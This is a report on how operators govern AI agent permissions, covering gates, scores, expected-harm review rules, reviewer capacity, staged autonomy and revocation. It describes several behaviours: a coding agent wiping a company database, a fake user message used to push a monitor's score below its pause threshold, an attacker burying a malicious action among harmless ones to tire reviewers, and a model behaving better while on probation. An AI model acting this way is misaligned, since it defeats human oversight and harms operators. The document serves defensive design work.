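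Harms that a monitor misses can affect people who are not customers, such as a colleague whose computing job the agent cancels. An operator who hears complaints about every false alarm but seldom hears from those people is likely to set the monitor's threshold too leniently.

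## What rule should connect audit evidence to permissions?

An operator who sets a monitor's threshold has chosen a rule for turning evidence into permission, perhaps without realising it. Audit evidence alone doesn't determine what that rule should be. Suppose auditors establish that an agent fails less than once in 20,000 actions. Whether it may delete a customer database still depends on who authorised the deletion, whether a backup exists and how much harm a mistake would do. Benchmarks and audits describe how well an agent performs, but they don't specify how its authority should change as new evidence arrives. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) calls this the "assurance-transition gap".

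Three kinds of rule could connect audit evidence to permissions. A weighted score adds up the evidence, counting some items more than others, and allows the action if the total is on the right side of a threshold. A set of mandatory gates allows the action only if every condition on a list holds. An expected-harm rule multiplies the chance of failure by the damage a failure would do, and compares the result with the cost of having someone check.

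### Scores and gates in use

Scores and gates both predate AI agents. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, 2020 guidance on controlling access to computer systems, describes both as ways to decide whether a person or program may use a resource. An organisation using gates sets separate criteria for every resource. If it uses a score instead, it sets weights and a threshold, and can respond to a low score by reducing access without removing it, for example by letting someone read a file but not change it.

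Microsoft's open-source *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives each agent a trust score out of 1,000. By default, an agent below 400 can only read, inside a sandbox. At 400 it gets standard tools, at 700 it can coordinate other agents, and at 900 it has full system access and can change the policies themselves. An agent might earn 900 points by writing thousands of routine reports, which would be weak evidence that it should be trusted to change the policies. Operators can change the thresholds, and the toolkit doesn't depend on the score alone. For example, a sample rule requires two approvals for any deletion.

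The main danger of a weighted score is that good results on one item can offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii found an example in a software vendor's introductory documentation, where a program quarantines a message if the weighted sum of three hazard probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two hazards are absent, so the program doesn't quarantine it. The same vendor's more detailed guide avoids the problem by setting a separate threshold for each hazard.

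### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a formal template for policies in which no score can make up for a failed gate. It has six parts:

- an autonomy boundary, which allows an action, denies it or requires a review;
- eligibility rules, which determine whether a particular model or tool may do a particular task;
- a transition policy, which chooses what happens next;
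- a statement of human authority and capacity, including who is responsible, what qualifications they need, how soon they must answer and how long their queue is;
- an evidence record for every transition, with the gate results, the reasons and the versions of everything involved;
- the mandatory gates.

The agent has permission to act only if

[*δ* = act] ∧ [*g*₁ = 1] ∧ [*g*₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [*g*ₖ = 1]

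where *δ* is the step that the transition policy has chosen, each *g* is the result of a gate that applies to the action, and ∧ means "and". A gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or a third value for "unknown". The formula requires a 1 from every gate, so an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does.

Under the contract, an unknown result doesn't count as a pass. Otherwise, an agent would have more freedom when its monitor crashed than when the monitor worked, and an attacker could gain permission by disabling a check. In Zhao's email example, a lost server log left an auditor unable to decide whether the email had complied with policy. If similar evidence had been missing before the email was sent, the contract would have held it back. A gate that doesn't apply to an action counts as satisfied only if the current policy records why it doesn't apply.

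A blocked action need not be the end of the task, because the transition policy has eight possible steps:

| Transition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Execute | Have an eligible model or tool carry out a step, such as writing a draft |
| Verify | Update the evidence |
| Retry | Repeat a step |
| Switch | Use a different model or tool |
| Escalate | Ask a person with authority |
| Defer | Wait in a safe state |
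| Act | Let the action take effect |
| Stop | End this course of action |

Retrying and switching use up a limited budget. Once it runs out, the agent can only escalate, defer or stop, so it can't keep trying variations until one gets through.

Zabolotnii lists six gates as a minimum. They require that:

- the action is within the agent's boundary, or a person has approved it;
- the information behind it is fresh and traceable;
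- the evidence record is complete and comes from valid sources;
- the model or tool is eligible for the task;
- a qualified reviewer can answer in time, if the action needs review;
- no earlier failure remains unresolved.

The example of an agent preparing a medication order shows how these work together. Zabolotnii gives the first two steps below, and the rest follow from the contract's other rules.

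| Situation | Result | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's medication list is out of date | The freshness gate fails | Retry with a new list |
| The list is now current, and policy requires a clinician's review | A qualified clinician can answer in time | Escalate |
| The clinician approves this exact order | All gates pass on a fresh check | Act |
| Or: no qualified clinician can answer before the deadline | The reviewer gate fails | Defer |

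The agent may have permission to read medication lists and submit orders, so software that checked only individual tool calls could have allowed every call in this sequence, including an order based on the outdated list.

### What happened in 174 constructed cases

Zabolotnii tested the permission formula on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of 174 constructed cases, 87 contained a deliberate fault and 87 were similar but acceptable. The formula was supposed to block 63 of the faulty changes, such as those that wrote outside the permitted folder or hid a password in encoded text. The other 24 needed a person's review because they moved or disabled tests.

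The gates and the weighted score used the same three yes-or-no warnings, about folder boundaries, secrets and tests. A simpler check looked only at the file path the agent declared and the format of the change.

| Outcome | Gates | Score, example settings | Score, tuned in hindsight | Simple check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowed, of 63 to block | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Allowed, of 24 to review | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
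| Refused, of 87 acceptable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes with the example settings from the vendor's documentation. But with the best settings, chosen after seeing the results, its decisions matched those of the gates in every case, including two mistaken refusals.

The zeros for the gates are also weaker evidence than they look, because they came after Zabolotnii improved the test detector and measured it again on the same cases. On the first run, the gates let through seven of the 24 changes that needed review. An earlier version of the paper reported 280 cases, but most were close copies of one another, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set with a distinct mechanism in each case.

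### When a score and a set of gates agree

The example settings gave the three warnings weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refused any change whose total reached 0.6, so no single warning was enough. Only seven changes reached the threshold, each with two warnings that added up to 0.70. A threshold of 0.25 or less would have refused a change for any one warning, as the gates do.

Zabolotnii proves that the score and the gates agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. If no warning fires, the total is zero and both rules allow the action. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one warning is enough to reach it, so both rules block the action. If the threshold is higher than a warning's weight, the score allows an action that sets off only that warning, but the gates block it.

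The proof assumes that the weights and the threshold are positive, that each warning is either on or off, that both rules use the same warnings, and that every warning fires alone in at least one case. Without the last assumption, two warnings might always fire together, and a higher threshold could then work equally well. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and only the 30 with thresholds of 0.25 or lower matched the gates.

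*Right-to-Act* (2026) argues that no choice of weights can guarantee a mandatory condition unless the score becomes a hard constraint. A low enough refusal threshold turns Zabolotnii's score into a hard constraint. Graded evidence makes this harder to do without side effects. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) considers scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer and 0 means that a gate has blocked the action. A weighted sum can still allow the blocked action if the other weights add up to at least the threshold. With three equal weights, a threshold of 0.7 prevents this, because the other two scores can contribute at most 0.67. But the same threshold would also refuse an action that scored 0.69 on all three, even though no gate had blocked it.

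### What the 124 blind cases revealed

For a fairer test, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases from the policy and a description of the gates. Codex did not see the detectors or any earlier results. By Codex's labels, the gates let through 35 of 79 faulty changes and refused one of 45 acceptable ones. The tuned score let through the same 35, and the score with the example settings let through 78.

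Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35. Two got through because of a flaw in the test software. Eleven contained dummy passwords, which the secret detector ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way the test detector was never meant to catch. The detectors should have caught the remaining 16, which included seven real-looking credentials, some split across several lines, and eight ways of switching off tests. The detectors therefore missed 16 of the 62 faults they should have caught, or 26% (95% interval 17% to 38%).

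This result matters more in practice than the contest between rules. Neither gates nor weights can act on a fault that no detector reports.

Constructed cases can't show how often such faults occur in real work, so 26% is not an estimate of a live miss rate. Zabolotnii also chose the gates that the experiment enforced, so whether they are the right ones remains open. Real detectors usually give uncertain scores instead of yes-or-no warnings. Nobody measured the delay or lost work that refusals would cause in a real organisation.

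A separate test covered the parts of the contract that depend on earlier events. In 18 short scenarios written by hand, the full contract made the expected decision every time, while a version that checked only the current gates did so in 12. In another 24 synthetic scenarios with 72 proposed actions, the contract's decisions matched those of two language-model judges on all 72, as did those of a conventional system that Zabolotnii built separately with the same memory and policy. The evidence therefore supports tracking versions and approvals, but gives no reason to prefer this contract to another careful implementation of the same policy.

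### Comparing expected harm with the cost of review

Gates determine which actions are unacceptable, but they don't say how much checking an acceptable action deserves. An expected-harm rule allows it without review if

*U* × *L* < *c*

where *U* is an upper bound on the probability of failure for that kind of action, *L* is the loss a failure would cause, and *c* is the cost of a review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the usual version, known as the cost-loss model, which uses a best estimate of the probability. Using an upper bound is more cautious, and it means that an agent with a short record gets more review than one with a long record.

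The table applies the rule to two actions. The losses are invented, and a review takes two minutes at $60 an hour.

| | Editing a project file | Deleting a live database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean reviews of similar actions | 300 | 60,000 |
| Upper bound on failure probability | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Loss from a failure | $20 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm, at most | $0.20 | $25 |
| Cost of a review | $2 | $2 |
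| Decision | Allow | Review |
| Clean reviews needed to skip review | 30 | 750,000 |

A programmer can restore the file from version control, so the agent needs only a short record before it can edit without review. A deleted database can't be recovered. Even though the agent's bound is 200 times better for deletions, the expected harm from one is still well above the cost of a review. No operator will observe an agent deleting 750,000 databases, and a long record of file edits can't substitute for those observations, because edits and deletions may fail for different reasons. In practice, the rule will require review of such deletions indefinitely.

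The check would also have to be synchronous, because an agent can do damage before a person has read an alert. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

The simple rule assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) corrects for this by adding the harm that remains after review. Review is then worthwhile if

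*c* + *r* × *L* < *p* × *L*

where *p* is the probability of failure without review and *r* is the probability that a failure remains after it. Suppose the database reviewer were no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The review would prevent $3.40 of the $25 in expected harm, so it would still be worth its $2, but $21.60 of the harm would remain. The operator would do better to find a reviewer who knows the database, or to take a backup first, which reduces the loss itself.

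Mistakes also spread when an agent builds on its own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. The best policy can then be to review only some actions, whereas without this effect an operator should review everything or nothing, depending on whether the harm exceeds the cost of review. In the paper's example, the operator should review about a fifth of actions when the initial harm is about a third of the cost of review, and almost all actions when it is 80% of the cost. These shares depend on how fast errors spread, which an operator would have to measure.

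### Choosing between more than two responses

An operator can also ask another model to verify an action, run it in a sandbox or ask the user what they meant. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) picks the response with the lowest sum of the expected harm that would remain and the cost of using that response. Some responses don't work for irreversible actions. For example, a sandbox doesn't help with a payment.

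In a simulation with 120,000 actions in each of 20 runs, a rule that considered only the probability of failure led to serious harm in 14.75% of tasks. CASEL reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. When CASEL could respond only by verifying actions, whether or not they were reversible, serious harm occurred in 15.53% of tasks, so most of the benefit came from matching the response to the action.

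A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times damage did slightly better on serious harm, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with CASEL's 8.7%. Limiting the total risk an agent could take during a task worsened results, because once the agent reached the limit, the system spent its effort on harmless late actions. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each response works, including that human approval removes 96% of failures, so their results rank the rules under those assumptions but do not predict how much harm any of them would prevent in use.

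### The case for scores and the case for gates

Scores can combine warnings that are too weak to justify a refusal by themselves. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and three independent warning signs are each ten times as common among harmful actions as among acceptable ones. An action with one of these signs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, but an action with all three has about a 1 in 11 chance. Separate gates for each sign would either stop far too many harmless actions or let through actions with all three signs.

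Scores can also respond to changes in behaviour more quickly than rules that an administrator has to edit. In NIST's example, an employee who usually opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100. Each request might satisfy the fixed criteria, but a score that included recent history could trigger another identity check.

Every added gate or monitor creates more chances for a needless stop, which can do serious harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. But one alert, which came close to blocking orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

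The argument for gates is strongest where an organisation has decided that no benefit can offset certain hazards. For example, an agent can't make up for a customer's missing consent to share data by working accurately. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) says the same of authorisation, which must not be treated as a mere penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If authorisation is unknown, the agent may ask but may not act.

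A rule based only on expected harm can treat a small loss and a ruinous one as equal. A one in ten chance of losing $10 and a one in a million chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $1, so a rule that requires a $2 review only when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the review would let both pass. An operator that could not survive the larger loss needs a separate limit on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore limits both the expected loss and the probability of a large loss, and lets an agent proceed only if it meets both limits and acting costs no more than abstaining.

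Gates that rely on independent records are also harder to deceive with false messages. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which software paused any action that a language-model monitor scored at 3 out of 10 or higher. Adding a fake message from the user lowered one harmful action's average score from 8.1 to 3.7, and the score fell below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. The fake message would not have created a grant on an authorisation server, so a gate that required one would still have blocked the action.

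### Scores route, gates decide

These arguments are compatible, because scores and gates can do different jobs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reserves absolute prohibitions for fixed checks and uses a risk score to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging. A workable order is to check the gates first, then compare expected harm with the cost of review, and use scores to choose the kind of review. The results for five actions might be:

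| Proposed action | Gates | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | All pass | Below cost of review | Run |
| Run an unfamiliar script with several weak warnings | All pass | Above cost of review | Test in a sandbox |
| Delete a live database | Approval required | Above cost of review | Ask a person |
| Delete a database whose backup status is unknown | Unknown | Not considered | Check the backup, then start again |
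| Send customer data to a forbidden address | Fail | Not considered | Stop |

The order prevents a low estimate of harm from overriding a failed gate. It also means people do not have to review every action that passes.

Permissions can depend directly on statistical evidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lets a system work automatically only if its score passes a threshold and the upper bound on each critical type of error is below its own limit. A system that reads amounts perfectly would still fail if it mistook payments for receipts too often, even if its average score were high.

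The operator still has to decide which checks count as gates. Under Zabolotnii's contract, a learned model can supply evidence but can't authorise a consequential action. Strictly applied, this would bar Claude Code's auto mode and Codex Auto-review from giving final approval for such actions, since both rely on a language model's judgement. That would give an attacker less to exploit, but people or fixed rules would have to handle many of the requests these systems now approve. Under the expected-harm rule, a good automated reviewer is probably enough for actions that are fairly easy to reverse, but deleting a live database justifies the inconvenience of a separate authorisation.

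### What happens when no reviewer is available

Human review offers no protection if the reviewer is absent or overloaded. When the contract requests a review, it therefore checks whether a qualified person can answer before the deadline. If nobody can, the agent must defer or stop. An unanswered request never counts as approval, so if a rule like the one in Microsoft's toolkit gives reviewers 30 minutes to respond, the action must stay blocked when the time runs out.

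Operators can predict some of these shortages. A reviewer who works six hours a day and spends two minutes on each request can handle 180 requests a day. If agents send 300, the queue grows by 120 a day, and soon no request will meet its deadline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, because a fast-moving queue may be a sign of approval fatigue.

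*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what could happen if operators ignored such limits. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan tested this on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, with the reviewer's capacity set at 25 reviews. When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the 64% of actions that an automated check rated riskiest reduced this to 42%.

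Turan also simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100. These results depend on an assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which makes the general pattern plausible but not the exact numbers.

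The accuracy of human reviewers can matter more than an agent's capability in determining which reliability targets a deployment can meet. *READY or Not* (2026) found this by recalculating which deployment policies would meet a range of targets if reviewers were right between 80% and 100% of the time.

When reviews are scarce, an operator should use them where they prevent the most harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that with room for *k* reviews, the lowest-cost policy is to review the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, skipping any where review would cost more than it saves. This policy works for actions that have passed every gate and for which review is helpful but optional. Actions that require review should go first, and any that exceed the review capacity have to wait.

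Waiting is safe only if the task can stay in a safe state during the delay. Waiting overnight to delete an old database does little harm, but a patient may need a drug within the hour. Zabolotnii acknowledges that a system that blocks by default can delay care or deny people a service. The contract therefore requires the operator to name someone responsible for the fallback. For the medication order, that person is a clinician who can prescribe the drug without the agent.

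## When should permissions be widened, and how are they withdrawn?

An operator can decide whether to allow a single action by comparing its expected harm with the cost of review. The operator also has to decide which kinds of action an agent may take without asking, and revise that decision as more evidence comes in. A common proposal is to give the agent almost no authority at first and widen its permissions in stages, separately for each kind of work. For example, an operator might trust an agent to restart a router long before trusting it to change a firewall.

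### Five stages and the evidence for each

Published schemes divide the path differently. The table combines elements of several:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only | Read records and note what it would do | A named owner and a lawful basis for reading the data |
| Suggesting | Propose actions that people carry out themselves | Its notes usually match what competent people did |
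| Acting with approval | Carry out an action once a person approves it | People rarely correct its suggestions, and reviewers catch planted errors |
| Acting within limits | Take listed kinds of action alone, up to a set number or value | The upper bound on its failure rate makes expected harm smaller than the cost of review, and the operator has tested how to stop it |
| Acting freely | Work alone across a whole area, under monitoring | A long record within limits, including unusual cases, and losses the operator could absorb |

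The biggest step is from acting with approval to acting within limits, because a person no longer catches the agent's mistakes before they take effect. Some agents should never reach the last stage, and mandatory gates still apply to those that do.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a staged system in live use at a large cloud provider, where agents diagnose and repair network faults. At the lowest level, the agents advise engineers. At higher levels they act with prior approval, then with review afterwards, and then alone on approved categories of fault. To move up, an agent must, for a minimum period, meet thresholds for its success rate, speed, needless or wrong actions, rollbacks, and how often people override it. After several months, the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults alone and made needless repairs in fewer than 5% of cases.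 Malik doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of faults or promotions, so the results show that staged permissions can work in practice but not how strict they need to be.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule for promotion. If *ρ* is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct, an agent moves up a stage when

*ρ*(now) < *ρ*(three batches ago), and *ρ*(now) ≤ *τ*, and a person signs off

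where *τ* is the highest acceptable correction rate. If the operator has a validated quality score, enough outputs must pass that as well. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that had been perfect all along, since it could not improve. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, but it measured the quality of outputs and did not test any promotions.

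A person has to approve wider permissions because test results can't determine who will answer for the agent's mistakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. It predicts that most applications will stay at the lower three of its five levels, where people at least supervise the agent as it works. For coding agents that merge and deploy code unattended, *Soei* (2026) proposes requiring signed records of where each output came from, a replayable log, and automatic revocation of permissions if quality falls.

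### How users widen permissions today

Individual users seldom follow schemes like these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

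Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention overall. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the shift away from approval may reflect users learning to change a setting.

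Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, and staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a success rate doesn't measure how much damage the failures did.

The study also sampled almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, though some may have been simulations.

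Later figures suggest that many users grant very broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as one allowing every Python command. Users can write such a rule without any evidence of how the agent has behaved.

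### Why a clean record is limited evidence

Suppose staff have approved 1,000 refunds proposed by an agent, and no problems have followed. This record partly reflects the reviewers' work, because they may have rejected the bad proposals. If the agent could refund at most $100, the record also contains no evidence about refunds of $5,000. Few corrections may be a sign of approval fatigue, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

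A past record is even weaker evidence when the model is new. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much weaker for self-driving cars, using cautious assumptions where the evidence is incomplete. In one example, a car's first software version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and engineers are 80% confident that the second version is safer. They may still need another 69 million fatality-free miles with the second version to claim with 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver.

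Old evidence also has diminishing returns. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean test scenarios in a new setting gave 84.4% confidence that a car met its safety target there. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised this only to about 89.9%, and more of them would have added little. An operator who replaces an agent's model may know even less about how the old and new versions compare.

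People can also adapt to whatever measure is used to decide permissions. A team that wants the agent promoted can stop overriding it if promotion depends on the override rate, or give it easy cases if promotion depends on the success rate. A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave better on probation than afterwards.

### Gathering evidence for the next stage

A trial run can provide evidence of how an agent would use permissions it doesn't yet have. The agent works on live cases as if it had the wider permissions, but the software records its tool calls instead of carrying them out. Reviewers then check the recorded calls. This works best for single decisions. In a long task, the software has to simulate the result of each unexecuted call, and later steps may depend on results the real calls would not have produced.

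The next stage should also be small compared with the record that supports it. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that an agent with *n* clean actions completes the next *m* without a failure is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 clean actions, the chance that the next 100 will all be clean is about 91%, but the chance for the next 10,000 is only 9%. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a well-tested agent, but a clean record always gives stronger support for permitting a short run of further actions than a long one.

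*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to aircraft. A new type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but the fleet may eventually make 100 million or more, so regulators can't demand evidence for all of them in advance. They can ask for confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and use that experience to judge the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach, called confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars.

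Near misses can reveal a problem before it causes harm. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends investigating all of them, since they are often much more common than accidents. For an agent, a near miss might be a deletion that a synchronous check blocked and a reviewer later confirmed would have been harmful.

Expiry dates limit how long an operator can rely on old evidence. A permission might lapse after 60 days unless someone renews it based on recent results, and end sooner if the operator changes the model, the tools or the agent's standing instructions. Changes outside the agent can also make old evidence inapplicable. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. If an operator tested a trading agent in calm markets, the results remain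 accurate after a crash, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone.

### Permissions for a single task

A permission can also expire at the end of each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a classifier that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the agent will need. The agent receives credentials for only those permissions and loses them when the task ends. Each department has a fixed limit on what the classifier can grant, and a few rules forbid risky combinations, such as both reading a database and sending web requests.

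Noyan tested this on 600 synthetic task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. A small language model was trained on 500 of the descriptions, and the other 100 were used for testing. With permissions weighted by risk, the department limits removed 27.9% of the access an agent would have had with all 15. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, and the rules against combinations removed nothing more.

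The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable classifier should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, but no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it granted more unneeded access.

The 84.4% counts all removed access, including permissions the tasks needed, so it has to be read alongside these losses. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. All the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker altered a task description to get more access.

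### Why withdrawal should need less evidence than granting

An operator can make two mistakes, leaving a permission with an unsafe agent or taking it from a safe one. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is unsafe, *H* the expected harm if an unsafe agent has the permission, and *W* the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting the agent is the better choice when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If *H* is $95,000 and *W* is $5,000, the threshold is 5%. The operator must therefore be at least 95% sure that the agent is safe before granting the permission, and a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe is enough to justify withdrawing it.

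Suppose, as in the earlier sequential test, that a safe agent fails in 0.1% of actions and an unsafe one in 1%. If the operator initially puts the probability that an agent is unsafe at 1%, one confirmed failure raises it to about 9%, which is enough to withdraw the permission. As in that test, it then takes about 254 clean actions to bring the probability back to 1%.

If the operator reinstated the agent as soon as the suspicion fell below 5%, about 72 clean actions would be enough, but the agent would be close to the threshold and could soon lose the permission again. An agent can gain and lose a permission repeatedly even when its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose reviewers check 200 actions a month and the agent's true failure rate is 1%. If the operator withdraws the permission after any month with three or more failures and restores it after any month with fewer, the agent's status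 will change about five times a year by chance.

Separate thresholds for withdrawing and restoring the permission reduce this. If the agent still loses the permission at three failures but regains it only after a month with none, its status changes a little over twice a year. The agent is also restricted about 70% of the time, which is wasteful if a 1% failure rate is acceptable. In that case the operator should raise the threshold for withdrawal and keep a rule that a single severe failure ends the permission at once.

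Weber and Taneja base demotion on the correction rate, so one bad output doesn't trigger it. Demotion is automatic, but a later promotion requires new evidence and another sign-off. In Malik's system, too many faults in one category lower the agent's level for that category only, and a surge across all categories can return the whole system to only giving advice.

Permissions should be withdrawn in response to confirmed failures rather than alarms alone, because most of a monitor's alarms are false when harm is rare. If alarms alone were enough, an attacker could also shut down a useful agent by setting them off. When an alarm is serious but unconfirmed, the operator can pause the agent, as long as someone investigates promptly.

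### Rechecking permission during a task

Ordinary access control checks permission when a program asks to use something. Usage control, a model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, keeps checking while the program uses it. A firm might let an agent read up to 50 customer records while a support case is open, provided it logs each one. Under usage control, the agent loses access when the case closes or when it tries to read the fifty-first record.

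An agent can still have permission to use a tool when the decision behind a particular action is out of date. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The agent may still make payments, but the approval no longer fits the claim. Their system handles this in four steps:

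1. It records the facts, rules and authority on which the approval depended.
2. If any of these changes, it marks the approval as stale, even if the original value later returns.
3. Immediately before payment, it checks whether the approval is still current, and accepts no new information between the check and the payment order.
4. If the approval is stale, it holds the payment and makes a new decision, which in this case sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

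Bhadane and colleagues tested the system on 42 cases they wrote by hand, using scripted proposals instead of a live agent. A comparison system that never revisited an approval let 15 of 23 actions take effect when it should have stopped them. The new system let through one, in which the facts changed after the action started but before it finished. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to people, while the comparison system sent five. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that any system that rechecked the rules just before acting could have caught many of the same changes. The test therefore mainly shows that the design works as specified.

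The system depends on a correct list of the facts behind each decision. In a separate stress test, a version that reacted to every change in a case made 74 unnecessary new decisions, while the version with a list made none. But if someone leaves a relevant fact off the list, an outdated approval can stay in force.

Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority so that outdated approvals can be rejected. If an agent queues a trade under version 41 and its trading limit then shrinks, the current version becomes 42 and a gateway rejects the trade. In a simulated trading system, the gateway stopped outdated orders before they reached the broker. The agent's authority also shrank when market conditions worsened and recovered when they improved. Shajari did not test a staged expansion of authority.

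The *MI9* framework (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses continuous authorisation, which means rechecking an agent's permissions when its goal, risk or behaviour changes. For example, if a retail banking agent tried to change system settings, MI9 would revoke its administrative access and leave it with read-only access. Wang and colleagues tested the whole framework, which also checks for forbidden sequences of actions and unusual behaviour, on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools, but it blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete.

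Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and scored the results, so the figures are weak evidence about real agents. The paper doesn't show how much continuous authorisation contributed to the results. It calculates its "false positive rate" by dividing false alarms by the number of detections, so its very low figure is not comparable with a rate that divides by the number of acceptable actions. Of the schemes by Malik, Noyan, Shajari, Bhadane and Wang, only Malik's has results from a live system.

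### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Changing a policy may not stop an agent that already has a working credential. Unless each service checks with the authorisation server at every call, the agent can use the credential until it expires. An agent that makes 12 calls a minute could make up to 720 more calls with a credential that lasts an hour, or up to 60 with one that lasts five minutes. Short-lived credentials need frequent renewal, so if the authorisation server fails, legitimate work will stop within minutes.

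The agent may have passed some of its authority to sub-agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving a sub-agent only the permissions that its part of the task requires. To withdraw those permissions, the operator needs complete delegation records. MI9's design tracks delegations and can extend a restriction on an agent to its sub-agents, so that the agent can't use them to get round it. Delegated credentials should also expire no later than the original credentials, in case another company's system never receives the cancellation.

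Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has bought an asset but not yet made the trade that would protect against a fall in its price. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment. It can monitor the agent more closely, let it finish its current task but start nothing new, take away some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its actions have no real effect.

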